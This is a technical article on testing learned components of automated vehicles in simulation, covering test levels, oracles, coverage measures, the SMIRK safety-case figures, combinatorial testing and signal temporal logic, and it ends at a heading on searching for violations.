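# Testing Learned Components Through Simulation: Deriving Test Cases, Sampling and Quantisation Gaps, and Layered Testing

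## Learned components, simulators and the levels of testing

A learned component is a part of a system that engineers build by fitting its behaviour to data instead of writing explicit rules. It is usually a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations with many adjustable numbers called weights. To build one that finds pedestrians, developers collect camera images in which people have drawn a box around every pedestrian. An optimisation program then adjusts the weights until the network's boxes closely match the human-drawn ones. The finished network takes in an image and outputs boxes, each with a confidence value.

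*Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes such a network as learned decision logic that serves as an input-output component of a larger software system, much of which may be ordinary code. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual modular design of a self-driving car, in which perception identifies objects and road structure, localisation estimates the car's position, planning chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering and braking commands. "End-to-end" designs replace some or all of this chain with a learned mapping from sensor data to driving decisions. Neural networks also control experimental aircraft and robots, but the vocabulary of simulation testing comes mostly from road vehicles.

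### A car that must brake for pedestrians

A car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) along a city street, and its camera delivers 20 images a second. A learned detector marks the pedestrians in each image, tracking logic links the marks that belong to the same person across successive images, and braking logic applies the brakes when that person is in the car's way.

While braking, the car slows at 7.5 m/s². Its braking distance is the square of its speed divided by twice the deceleration, or 15² / (2 × 7.5) = 15 m. The car travels another 7.5 m in the half second between the first image in which the detector finds the pedestrian and the start of braking. The detector therefore has to find the pedestrian at least 22.5 m away.

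Braking at 5 m/s² is hard braking. *UN Regulation No 171* (UNECE, 2024), the international rule for systems that steer and brake while a human driver keeps watch, describes a risk of imminent collision as one where a braking demand below 5 m/s² can no longer prevent the crash. At 15 m/s, that point is 22.5 m from the obstacle (15² / 10), which is also the distance by which the example's detector must have succeeded.

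The car moves 0.75 m between images. If the detector finds the pedestrian one frame late, the car has 14.25 m left for braking and reaches the pedestrian at about 3.4 m/s, a brisk jogging pace. If the detector is ten frames late, the car reaches the pedestrian at 10.6 m/s.

### What a test case consists of

A test case fixes the starting conditions, the inputs and a pass criterion before anyone runs the test. Steimle, Menzel and Maurer (2019), in *A Method for Classifying Test Bench Configurations in a Scenario-Based Test Approach*, describe a test case as a scenario plus evaluation criteria. A scenario describes a scene and how it unfolds. Their scenarios have five layers: the road, traffic infrastructure such as signs and signals, temporary changes to either such as roadworks, movable objects, and environmental conditions.

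"A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van" is a scenario, but nobody can run it until every parameter has a value. In a concrete version, the pedestrian is 1.7 m tall, wears a dark coat and starts walking at 1.4 m/s when the car is 30 m away, at dusk, on a wet road, with the van's position and all other parameters also specified. Which scenarios matter depends on the roads, weather, traffic and other conditions in which the system is approved to operate. The standards call these conditions the "operational design domain".

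A test also needs an oracle, which is a means of deciding whether the observed output was correct. For the whole car, the oracle can be a simple check of whether the car stopped before it reached the pedestrian. For the detector alone, it is usually a set of boxes drawn by people, which are sometimes wrong.

### What a simulator contains

A simulator is software that computes how a scenario unfolds. The scene contains the road, buildings, weather and light. The actors are the other vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, whose movements follow rules or recordings. Sensor models turn the scene into the data that a camera, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light) would produce from the car's position. The vehicle physics converts steering and braking commands into motion, and a clock synchronises all of these parts.

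Few simulators model every part equally well. *Simulation to Reality* (2025) places CARLA, an open simulator used in much academic work, among those that specialise in sensor data, and CarMaker among those that specialise in vehicle dynamics. A single part can also be modelled in more or less detail. Steimle and colleagues mention single-track vehicle models, which merge the left and right wheels into one, and double-track models, which keep them separate. The detail needed depends on the test. According to the University of York's *Using simulation*, tests of sensing need a close match to raw sensor data and an accurate model of environmental effects, but no detailed model of how the vehicle moves. For a test of the pedestrian detector, the contrast between a dark coat and a wet road at dusk matters a great deal and the brake hydraulics hardly at all, whereas for a test of the braking logic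 the hydraulics matter far more than the contrast.

Some simulators are now learned too. Waymo (2026), which operates driverless taxis, adapted a general video-generating model from Google DeepMind to produce matching camera and lidar data. Engineers can change the road layout, the behaviour of other road users or the weather, in some cases by typing a description. Such a simulator can generate scenes that no car in the fleet has recorded. But both the component under test and its simulated surroundings then come from networks fitted to data, so either may cause a strange result.

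Simulated time is separate from real time. As CARLA's *Synchrony and time-step* explains, a simulator with a fixed step of 0.05 s takes twenty steps to recreate one second, however long the computer needs to run them. This step matches the example's camera, which takes one image per step, or one every 0.75 m of road. Physics requires finer steps, so CARLA divides each step into at most six substeps of about 0.017 s, and the documentation therefore warns against steps longer than 0.1 s.

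In CARLA's synchronous mode, the simulator waits for the connected software before it moves on. Otherwise, results can depend on the computer's speed. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) reports this problem with a self-driving golf cart that used YOLO, an object-detection network. The set-up could process only about 57 seconds of simulated driving in each minute, and the delay accumulated. At 15 m/s, a vehicle travels 45 m in the three missing seconds. The timing also varied from run to run, so the team could not repeat a test exactly.

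### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the inputs are fixed or recorded, and the component's outputs cannot change them. In a closed-loop test, the outputs affect what the component receives next. Suppose an engineer replays a recording of a vehicle approaching a pedestrian. The detector receives the same images whether or not it finds the pedestrian, and a late braking command does not change them either. In a closed-loop test, the pedestrian would appear closer in the next image after a late braking command than after an earlier one.

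As Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, open-loop tests are fast and almost perfectly repeatable, whereas a closed-loop evaluation in CARLA can take hours for each model and give different scores on different runs. But in open-loop tests, recorded road users never react and small errors never build up. Wang and colleagues compared published scores for seven driving systems and found no significant relation between closed-loop performance and the traditional open-loop measure, the distance between the planned path and the recorded one. The system with the smallest path error came second to last in closed-loop driving.

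Newer open-loop scores that count collisions and progress did much better. Across eight systems, their ranking agreed closely with the closed-loop one (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). However, one very cautious system fell from third place in the open-loop ranking to fifth in the closed-loop one, because the closed-loop benchmark penalises driving too slowly. Eight systems are a small sample, and all the figures come from other people's papers, so the 0.90 is probably encouraging rather than conclusive.

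Practitioners who took part in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) reported running open-loop tests mainly on individual components such as perception, and closed-loop tests on interactions and decisions. One complained that without feedback it is hard to measure how a perception error affects downstream modules.

### The four layers, and the labels that cut across them

Testing a learned component proceeds in four layers, which differ in how much of the real system is present.

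A module test examines the learned component alone. Testers might run the pedestrian detector on thousands of labelled images and count how many of the pedestrians at 22.5 m it finds. A subsystem test joins the component to the parts it directly works with, here the tracking and braking logic, and can show whether the braking command arrives within the half second. Simulation of the whole system puts the complete driving software in a simulated car on a simulated street, so that testers can see whether the car stops in time. A field test uses the real car, either on a closed site with a dummy pedestrian or in public traffic.

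Other schemes divide testing differently. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) describes the unit, component, system and vehicle levels in ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles. *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild* (2023) adds an "input test", which checks the training and test data for faults before the model test.

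Simulation can be used to test the first two layers as well as the third, which is named after it. *Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities* (2024) describes a project that drove a simulated car along a predetermined path in CARLA and fed the resulting images to the perception model of Openpilot, a driver-assistance program. This is an open-loop module test in which the simulator supplies the images. Bloomfield and colleagues even count running an image classifier on sample files as "fully virtual simulation". A detector reported to have "passed in simulation" may therefore not have been tested in a setup where a vehicle could brake in response to its output.

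Engineers also label tests by what they place "in the loop". Each label names the most real part of the set-up:

| Label | Real part | Simulated part | Layers it can serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | None; the driving logic is still a model in a development tool | Vehicle, sensors and surroundings | Module, subsystem, early whole-system simulation |
| Software-in-the-loop | Driving software, on ordinary computers | Vehicle, sensors and surroundings | Module, subsystem, whole-system simulation |
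| Hardware-in-the-loop | Computing or sensing hardware | Its inputs and usually the rest of the car | Module, subsystem, whole-system simulation |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | A complete vehicle, on a test bed or a track | Some or all of the surroundings | Between whole-system simulation and field test |

These are the common meanings, but usage varies. The Openpilot project called its fixed-path test of a perception model "model-in-the-loop", while UNECE uses the term for quick algorithm development without dedicated hardware. Bloomfield and colleagues put an entire golf cart on rollers in a laboratory, with a printed panel of a car in front of it, and called this hardware-in-the-loop, though many engineers would call it vehicle-in-the-loop. A hardware-in-the-loop test can also use staged inputs, such as that panel, instead of a simulator. Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that the labels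 "do not uniquely specify which components are simulated or real".

It is more dependable to describe a test set-up part by part. Steimle and colleagues list ten parts and classify each as real, emulated (replaced by a physical stand-in) or simulated. The obstacle ahead may be a production car, a car-shaped balloon or a computer model. Rain may be natural, come from a sprinkler or be simulated. A radar may well respond differently to the balloon than to the car, and labelling the set-up only "real" or "simulated" would hide that difference.

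### Why simulation became the main method

The scenario with the parked van shows most of the reasons for using a simulator. No one may stage it with a real person on a public road. On a closed track a crew can use a dummy, but has to reset it after every run and wait for dusk and rain. In a simulator an engineer can choose ten walking speeds, ten starting distances, ten coats and ten levels of light, and run all 10,000 combinations. At ten seconds each, that takes about 28 hours on one machine in real time, or 17 minutes on a hundred machines. If the car fails in one run, the engineer can change a single thing and run it again, provided simulated time advances the same way in both runs.

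Steimle and colleagues add that simulation can run faster than real time and that its models are reusable, and they recommend it wherever it gives valid results. Simulation is especially useful for learned components, because each retraining produces a somewhat different network for which old results may no longer hold. Demonstrating safety by driving on public roads alone would take hundreds of millions of miles, too many to repeat after every retraining. Closed-loop testing adds another difficulty because the car must act on its own mistakes. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) therefore describes closed-loop evaluation as confined to simulation, which is slightly too strong, since a test track with dummies also closes the loop.

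By February 2026, Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver. Its software had also driven billions of miles in simulation, where testers could create events such as a tornado or a stray elephant.

Companies still run physical tests, however. Song, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *In the Driver's Seat*, interviewed nine practitioners at nine companies in six countries, and nearly all described a mix of tests, from pure models to complete vehicles. Two stressed moving suitable tests into simulation because physical ones are slow, costly and potentially hazardous. The interviewees still wanted real equipment for testing hardware behaviour, communication delays or sensor effects. They also returned to earlier layers when the software or the scenarios changed.

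Regulators require a similar mixture. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The rules require manufacturers to produce evidence from simulation, track tests and real-world trials, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must also show that their virtual test tools are credible because of the reality gap, the difference between what happens in simulation and in the corresponding real situation.

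## Why requirements do not readily yield test cases

Testers of conventional software have derived test cases from requirements for decades. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes the version of this procedure in the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262. Engineers identify a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian, set a safety goal to counter it, and refine that goal step by step into requirements for individual pieces of software. They then test each piece against its own requirement. This procedure depends on engineers being able to write a complete requirement at every step.

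### The procedure on a small rule

Suppose the example car's braking logic is required to command full braking if and only if an object is in the car's path and the time to collision is 1.5 s or less. The time to collision is the distance to the object divided by the car's speed, so at 15 m/s the 1.5 s limit corresponds to 22.5 m.

A tester first divides the possible inputs into equivalence classes, which are sets of inputs that the requirement treats alike, so that one member can stand for the rest. The three classes here are near objects in the path, distant objects in the path, and objects outside the path. The tester then adds boundary values, because programmers often make mistakes at the edges of a class, such as writing "less than" where they meant "less than or equal to". The expected outputs follow directly from the requirement.

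| Test | In path? | Time to collision | Expected command | Reason for the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.8 s | Brake | Near object in the path |
| 2 | Yes | 3.0 s | None | Distant object in the path |
| 3 | No | 0.8 s | None | Object outside the path |
| 4 | Yes | 1.49 s | Brake | Just inside the boundary |
| 5 | Yes | 1.50 s | Brake | On the boundary |
| 6 | Yes | 1.51 s | None | Just outside the boundary |

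Each test is labelled with the requirement's number, and so is the line of code that implements the requirement. This traceability lets an engineer who changes 1.5 s to 2 s find every line and test that the change affects.

Finally, the tester measures code coverage, the share of the program that the tests have exercised. Statement coverage counts the lines that ran, and branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision. For the most critical programs, DO-178C, the guidance for software in aircraft, requires a stricter measure called modified condition/decision coverage, in which tests must show that each condition can change the decision on its own. Tests 1 and 2 do this for the time to collision, and tests 1 and 3 do it for the object's position. If a programmer had added a branch that suppresses braking at walking pace, the six tests might never run it, and the coverage report would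 then show code that no requirement explains.

Six tests check this program fairly thoroughly because it has only two behaviours and the requirement specifies where it switches between them.

### Examples in place of a specification

The requirement "brake in time for pedestrians" can go through the first steps of the same procedure. Simple mechanics turns it into "find every pedestrian in the car's path by the time the car is 22.5 m away". The next refinement would have to state what a pedestrian looks like in an image. An engineer might try "an upright figure between 1 and 2 m tall, with two legs", but this excludes a person in a wheelchair and anyone whose legs are hidden behind a parked van, and it includes a shop mannequin. Salay and Czarnecki point to evidence that rules can capture such human categories only in part, and that people also need examples to convey them.

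Developers therefore supply the examples. In a set of safety-argument templates written at the consultancy Adelard, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) treat the training data as the learned component's functional requirements and compare it to a design model from which a tool generates code. The comparison is useful, but a specification covers an unlimited number of inputs, including ones that nobody has thought of. Salay and Czarnecki object that a training set contains only its own members and may not represent other inputs. Successful training does not verify the network either, because training fits it to those same examples.

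Requirements for a learned component are also harder to trace. A team can link "detect pedestrians in dark clothing" to a group of training images and a group of tests, but not to particular weights. It can therefore show that the network handles certain examples, but not that it handles every instance. The team also cannot change the network's behaviour by editing one line, as it could when changing 1.5 s to 2 s in conventional code. It has to add images and retrain, which may alter every weight.

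Salay and Czarnecki estimated how much of ISO 26262 still applies under these conditions. They weighted each of the standard's testing and verification methods by how strongly the standard recommends it, then worked out which ones engineers could still use. Without a specification, 52% of testing and 50% of verification remained, even if engineers could read and understand the implementation. With a specification but an unreadable implementation, 97% of testing remained but only 26% of verification, which includes inspections and walkthroughs. The missing specification therefore limits testing far more than the unreadable network does.

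Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, name the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu as a rare application in which engineers have an independent specification for what the network should compute. Solvers could check by mathematical proof that a neural version of that system never gives inconsistent alerts (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*), but no one can state a comparable property for "pedestrian".

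### One class, different outputs

A tester can still define equivalence classes for the detector, such as "adult in a dark coat, at dusk, 20 to 25 m away", but one successful test is weak evidence that the detector will handle the rest of the class. The network computes a separate confidence value from each image's pixels, and that value may fall on either side of the threshold for reporting a pedestrian. This differs from the braking rule, which applies the same comparison to every member of a class and produces the same result.

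Alves and colleagues describe an extreme form of this, in which an attacker changes a few pixels of a stop sign and a network classifies it as a birdcage, though a person sees no difference. Such images are made deliberately, so they do not show how often a camera would record an equally misleading image by chance. In a more ordinary example from Hawkins and colleagues, testers run a network that predicts stopping distances, using evenly spaced values of temperature, humidity and precipitation, and it behaves safely everywhere except at three isolated points. Boundary-value analysis would not have led testers to these points, because the network's boundaries were learned in training and nobody knows where they lie.

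Testers can respond by dividing the classes more finely, which does help. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents the complete safety case for the learned part of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that exists only in a simulator. On the images set aside for the final check, the detector found 99.9% of pedestrians within 80 m, but only 84% of those cut off by the edge of the image. Pedestrians at the edge clearly need their own class, but a single test image from that class would succeed about five times out of six, and the tester could not use its result to predict the next one reliably. Further subdivision may produce classes with more uniform results, but nothing guarantees a class in which one image can represent all the others.

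### The oracle problem

An oracle is a way to decide whether a test output is correct, and the oracle problem is the lack of a reliable one. The requirement serves as an oracle for the braking rule. Human labels are a weaker oracle for the detector because they depend on how the labellers reach agreement. Hawkins and colleagues cite a medical study in which three retinal specialists first settled labels by majority vote and later by discussing the cases. The same model had 30% fewer errors when measured against the second set of labels.

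A simulator removes this difficulty because it contains the exact position of every pedestrian it draws. The SMIRK team exported the correct outlines pixel by pixel, but they still had to decide how closely a predicted box must match the true one. They chose a common measure called intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. A value of 1 means the boxes coincide. The team counted 0.5 or more as a correct detection and anything less as a false one.

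In one image used by Borg and colleagues, the detector found the pedestrian but scored only 0.3, probably because a single visible pixel below the person's arm had stretched the ground-truth box. The evaluation therefore counted a false detection, although braking would have been the right response if that person had been in front of the car. Borg and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that tests on single images need to be accompanied by tests of the whole braking system.

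At that level the oracle looks simpler, but someone still has to choose it. The team ran 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, and the test passed if SMIRK started emergency braking, which it did in all 25. In one of them, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 m away, and the car had slowed only from 16.00 m/s to 15.99 m/s when it hit them. That run passed, but it and one other would have failed if the criterion had been "no collision". Testers would then have had to ask whether any system could have stopped in time.

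Many requirements for learned components also allow a certain proportion of errors, so no individual result can show whether the component meets them. If a detector may miss up to 7% of pedestrians, one miss does not violate the requirement, and nine misses in a hundred images are only weak evidence of a violation. A detector with a true miss rate of exactly 7% would miss nine or more in about 27% of such tests, even if the images were independent of each other.

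The choice of statistic matters too. If only 1% of images contain a pedestrian, a detector that never reports one is right 99% of the time. Bloomfield and colleagues describe this effect for rare phenomena in general. Some errors are also more serious than others. Hawkins and colleagues note that misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is worse than misreading it as 30 mph, but each adds one to a plain error count. Some later methods, such as metamorphic tests, compare outputs for related inputs, so they do not need a known correct answer.

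### What coverage measures in a network

The program that runs a neural network is short and repetitive. It multiplies inputs by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function (often one that replaces negative numbers with zero), and passes the results to the next layer. Every image goes through the same lines, so a single photograph of an empty street would execute nearly all of the code and probably both outcomes of its few decisions. Whether the network can recognise a pedestrian depends on the weights, which code coverage does not measure because it treats them as data. Alves and colleagues warn that full structural coverage of a network "may yield little insight" into what it has learned.

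Researchers have proposed neuron coverage as a replacement for code coverage. A neuron is a small unit that computes a weighted sum, and neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. The tools DeepXplore and DeepTest search for inputs that raise this share. Hawkins and colleagues accept that the results may serve as verification evidence because the results can point to unusual inputs, but they add that neuron coverage is not strictly analogous to code coverage.

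If a line of code never runs during testing, either a test is missing or the line has no purpose. A neuron that never becomes active, however, corresponds to no requirement, and one that does become active may have contributed to a wrong answer. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) generated test suites with higher neuron coverage and found that these detected fewer defects, contained inputs that were less natural and were more biased towards particular outputs. This is fairly strong evidence against using neuron coverage as a target.

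It probably makes more sense to measure coverage of the operating conditions by counting which combinations of weather, distance and clothing the tests include. Alves and colleagues mention combinatorial testing as a possible source of better measures. This count is at least based on conditions in the requirement, though it has the same problem as equivalence classes.

### From the car's requirement to the detector's

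Even with perfect labels and sensible classes, an engineer has to decide how good the detector must be, which requires a number that relates errors in single images to the car's behaviour.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind the parked van and is visible in five images up to and including the one at 22.5 m. One detection is enough to start the braking process in time. In each image, the detector has a 10% chance of missing the pedestrian. If the errors are independent, the chance of missing all five is 0.1⁵ = 0.00001, or one approach in 100,000. If the errors are fully shared, so that whatever hides the pedestrian in one image hides them in all five, the chance is 10%, or one approach in ten.

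Independence is a poor assumption here because the first and last of the five images are only 0.2 s apart. The car travels 3 m in that time, and the coat, the light and the wall behind the pedestrian hardly change. The errors will usually fall somewhere between fully independent and fully shared, but even an occasional shared cause has a large effect. Suppose that in one approach out of 20 the contrast is so poor that the detector misses every image, and that in the other 19 it misses about 5.3% of images independently. The average miss rate is still 10%, but the detector misses all five images in about 5% of approaches, which is some 5,000 times the figure for independent errors.

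To write a requirement for the detector, the engineer must do this calculation in reverse. If the car may find the pedestrian too late in one approach out of 10,000, the allowable miss rate per image is 15.8% (the fifth root of 0.0001) with independent errors, but only 0.01% with fully shared errors. The first limit is almost 1,600 times the second, and "brake in time for pedestrians" doesn't specify which to use. The right limit depends on how a particular detector's errors cluster, and that detector may not exist yet when engineers write the requirement.

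### The numbers in the SMIRK safety case

Borg and colleagues addressed this problem carefully in SMIRK, an emergency braking system for country roads. Its radar looks for objects that the car will hit within 4 s, and a learned detector then determines from the camera image whether the object is a pedestrian. The top requirement is to start emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Borg and colleagues split this requirement into two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking for something else ("ghost braking"). They gave each hazard its own requirement for the learned component and then wrote numerical limits.

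A second network acts as a safety filter against ghost braking. It compresses the part of the image around the detected object and then reconstructs it. If the reconstruction is poor, the object probably does not resemble the training data, and the filter rejects the detection. The table gives the results on the verification images, which the developers had never used.

| Quantity | Limit | Detector alone | With safety filter |
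|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as checked | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector also had to place pedestrians within 50 cm of their true position, and its largest error was 12.8 cm. It had to process at least ten images a second, and the slowest took about 0.05 s.

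The limit on sequences of five images is the most interesting because it directly addresses clustered errors. In the team's own results, the detector alone missed about 0.14% of pedestrians within 80 m. If those misses had been independent, roughly 0.002% of the sequences would have contained two or more, but the actual figure was 0.13%, about 70 times as high. A limit on single images would not have revealed this clustering.

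But the written requirement allows two or more misses in only 1% of sequences, whereas the team checked the results against 3%. The detector with its filter reached 2.3%, so it passed the check but failed the requirement. The filter accounts for nearly all of these misses. It brought false detections below their limit but raised the number of missed pedestrians within 50 m from 165 to more than 2,900.

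The figure for correct detections has a different flaw. The team divided by all images within the range, including several thousand without a pedestrian, so even a faultless detector would have scored little more than 96%. The detector alone found 99.9% of the pedestrians actually present. "An accuracy of 93%" could refer to either calculation.

The origin of the limits is also hard to trace. Borg and colleagues took the 93% from AMLAS, where Hawkins and colleagues offer it as an example of a performance requirement, and then confirmed that SMIRK worked with it. They did not derive it from a tolerable number of collisions. The limits do not follow from one another either. A detector that missed exactly 7% of pedestrians, independently from image to image, would have two or more misses in 4.2% of sequences, well over the permitted 1%.

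### How much better requirements can achieve

One could reply that these difficulties reflect immature practice and that disciplined requirements work would close much of the gap. AMLAS is the most developed version of this view. Its process starts from the hazards of the whole system and derives requirements for the learned component, then requirements for the data, and finally tests carried out by people independent of the developers. In its running example, "identify pedestrians that are on or close to the crossing" becomes a requirement that bounding boxes be at most 10% larger than necessary, then a maximum position error of five pixels and an accuracy of 0.93. The component must also cope with a defined range of lighting and with any pose.

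Bloomfield and colleagues collected "defeaters", reasons why a safety argument might fail, and one of them is the difficulty of deriving test cases from requirements when testing in simulation. Their remedies are to review the test cases, generate more of them, test at several levels from the module to the field, and keep revising the requirements. They point out that trying to write a test can also show that a requirement was too vague, if nobody can say what the expected result is. Alves and colleagues add that even if a learned component has no detailed requirements, the function around it should have them. For example, a conventional test can check whether the car stops in front of the pedestrian.

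SMIRK supports much of this. Every numerical limit is paired with a measurement, and engineers from a company that had not developed the detector led the verification. A stricter review would have caught two mistakes, the mismatch between 1% and 3% and the odd denominator. Outsiders can find them only because the team wrote down its requirements and published the counts.

Other problems would remain after any review. One requirement is that the detector identify pedestrians "irrespective of their appearance". The simulator's catalogue offered eight human figures, and the final check of the detector used three of them: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. More figures would improve the test, but no number of them would cover the requirement fully, because nobody can list every appearance a pedestrian may have. Hawkins and colleagues recognise this as a "semantic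 gap" between what people intend and what they can write down, and consider it very hard to formalise a complete set of concrete requirements for such tasks. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that their remedies may reduce a doubt without removing it.

The remaining option is to promise less. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest stating more clearly which cases a component can and cannot detect, although this makes the system less useful. The SMIRK team did this from the start by restricting the operating conditions to clear daylight on a rural road, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. They could write a complete safety case within those limits, but the limits exclude parked vans, dusk and wet roads.

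## Methods for producing test cases

Engineers can use several methods to turn a requirement such as "brake in time for pedestrians" into simulator runs that include conditions the car will meet, such as parked vans, dusk and wet roads. They often combine methods, because each starts from different material and misses different failures.

### From operating conditions to concrete values

Scenario refinement starts with the operating conditions and narrows them in steps. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018) proposed the three levels that most later work uses. A functional scenario describes a situation in ordinary words, a logical scenario turns the words into parameters with ranges, and a concrete scenario gives each parameter one value. The parked-van scenario could pass through the levels like this:

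| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| Operating conditions | City streets, up to 54 km/h, daylight and dusk, dry or wet |
| Functional scenario | A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van in front of the car |
| Logical scenario | Car at 8–15 m/s; pedestrian at 0.8–2.0 m/s, 20–40 m ahead; light of 10–10,000 lux |
| Concrete scenario | Car at 15 m/s; pedestrian at 1.4 m/s, 30 m ahead; light of 50 lux |

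An engineer can then build the concrete scenario in a simulator or stage it on a track. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) uses the term "executable scenario" for both.

One logical scenario yields many concrete ones. In an example from *SceML* (2021), a car turns right while a bicycle crosses the street. The lane is 2.5–3.5 m wide, the car moves at 1–2 m/s and the bicycle at 0.8–1.2 m/s. These ranges give 11 × 11 × 5 = 605 concrete scenarios in steps of 0.1 and 3,969 in steps of 0.05. The number grows without limit as the steps get smaller.

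The ranges can come from regulations or recorded traffic. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) mentions a car manufacturer that derived logical scenarios for an automated lane-keeping system from a UN regulation. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) instead took concrete scenarios from recorded traffic. Neither source is likely to supply many rare situations, because a regulation covers what its drafters thought of and recordings contain mostly ordinary driving.

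Refinement makes a scenario runnable, but it doesn't determine which of the 605 versions to run. It also doesn't fill gaps in the verbal description, so if nobody mentions umbrellas, no parameter will vary them. The engineer still has to add a pass criterion, because refinement doesn't supply an oracle.

### Covering every pair of values

Combinatorial testing helps with the choice of versions. The engineer lists the factors and a few values for each, and a program returns a short list of runs, called a covering array, in which every combination of any two values occurs at least once. Three factors with two values each have eight combinations, but four runs cover every pair:

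| Run | Coat | Light | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dark | Day | Wet |
| 2 | Dark | Dusk | Dry |
| 3 | Light | Day | Dry |
| 4 | Light | Dusk | Wet |

A dark coat occurs with both kinds of light and both kinds of road, and dusk occurs on both kinds of road. However, no run has a dark coat at dusk on a wet road, the combination most likely to hide a pedestrian.

The saving grows quickly with the number of factors. Ten factors with four values each have 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, which would take about 121 days to run at ten seconds each. The same factors have only 720 pairs of values, because there are 45 ways to choose two factors and each choice has 16 pairs. A list that covers every pair needs at least 16 runs, because any two factors have 16 pairs of values between them.

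A list of 28 runs is enough and is easy to construct. For five factors, a standard table of 16 runs covers every pair of values. Giving each factor a partner that copies its value makes ten factors, and the 16 runs then cover every pair except those where a factor and its partner differ. There are 12 such pairs of unequal values, and one extra run can cover the same pair in all five partnerships, so 12 extra runs complete the list. The whole list takes less than five minutes. A list of 28 random runs would miss about 118 of the 720 pairs on average.

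But the ten factors also have 7,680 combinations of three values. Each run contains 120 of them, so 28 runs can contain at most 3,360, or 44%. If a failure needs three particular values at once, the list may well miss it. Engineers can require every combination of three or four values to occur, but this makes the list longer.

*Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to a car with a learned detector. Its street scene had 16 factors, including the models and colours of five vehicles, the colours of a pedestrian's shirt and trousers, and fog. These factors could be combined in more than 31 billion ways, but 47 runs covered all 2,562 pairs of factor values.

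Evidence suggests that combinations of two to four inputs reveal more than 90% of failures in software. It is unclear whether this holds for neural networks, whose output depends on all the pixels together. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that found the pedestrian but missed the car in a scene with a white car and white trousers. When the car model was changed but the colours were not, the network found the car but missed the pedestrian, and no single input value explains either error.

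A covering array also leaves out any factor that nobody listed. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, measured pair coverage for a network that marks railway track in images. The test images contained 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels (99.7%), but the weather labels included only sun, rain and cloud, not fog. When they added artificial fog to the same images, the network's score for overlap with the true track area fell from 57.7% to 43.9%.

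### Requirements as formulas

Engineers can use signal temporal logic (STL) to check whether a run has passed, since neither method does this. STL is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, such as distance or speed. A formula combines comparisons using "and", "or" and "not", and time operators such as "always" and "eventually", which can have time limits. From a formula and a recorded run, the engineer computes a robustness value, which is positive if the run met the requirement and negative if it broke it. The size of the value indicates by how much.

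A program works the value out from the inside of the formula:

| Part of the formula | Its value |
|---|---|
| Distance is above 2 m | Distance minus 2 |
| Not A | The value of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | The smaller of the two values |
| A or B | The larger of the two values |
| Always A | The smallest value of A during the period |
| Eventually A | The largest value of A during the period |

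For the requirement "the distance to the pedestrian is always above 2 m", the robustness value is the smallest value of *d(t)* − 2 during the run, where *d(t)* is the distance in metres at time *t*. If the car's minimum distance is 3.1 m, the value is 3.1 − 2 = +1.1. If the minimum is 1.4 m, the value is 1.4 − 2 = −0.6. The verdict on the first run could change only if the recorded distance were at least 1.1 m smaller at some instant.

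Formulas can also express requirements on the detector and on how detection relates to the car's behaviour. One of the five that Tuncali and colleagues wrote in 2019 effectively requires the sensor to detect any visible but undetected object within a set time, unless the object goes out of view first. Another rules out a collision shortly after a period of poor detection. A third, for comfort, forbids three brake releases in quick succession.

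STL makes the pass criterion exact, but the criterion may still be wrong. An engineer has to choose the 2 m threshold, and the formula does not define what counts as a pedestrian.

The size of the robustness value also depends on the units. Suppose a requirement combines distance with deceleration, and a run meets the two parts with margins of 1.1 m and 0.3 m/s². The value is the smaller number, 0.3, which comes from the deceleration. If the engineer recorded distance in kilometres, the value would be 0.0011, which comes from the distance. The verdict would stay the same, but a program guided by the value would work on distance instead of deceleration. The calculation also covers only the instants the simulator recorded, so it can miss a violation between two time steps.

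### Searching for a violation

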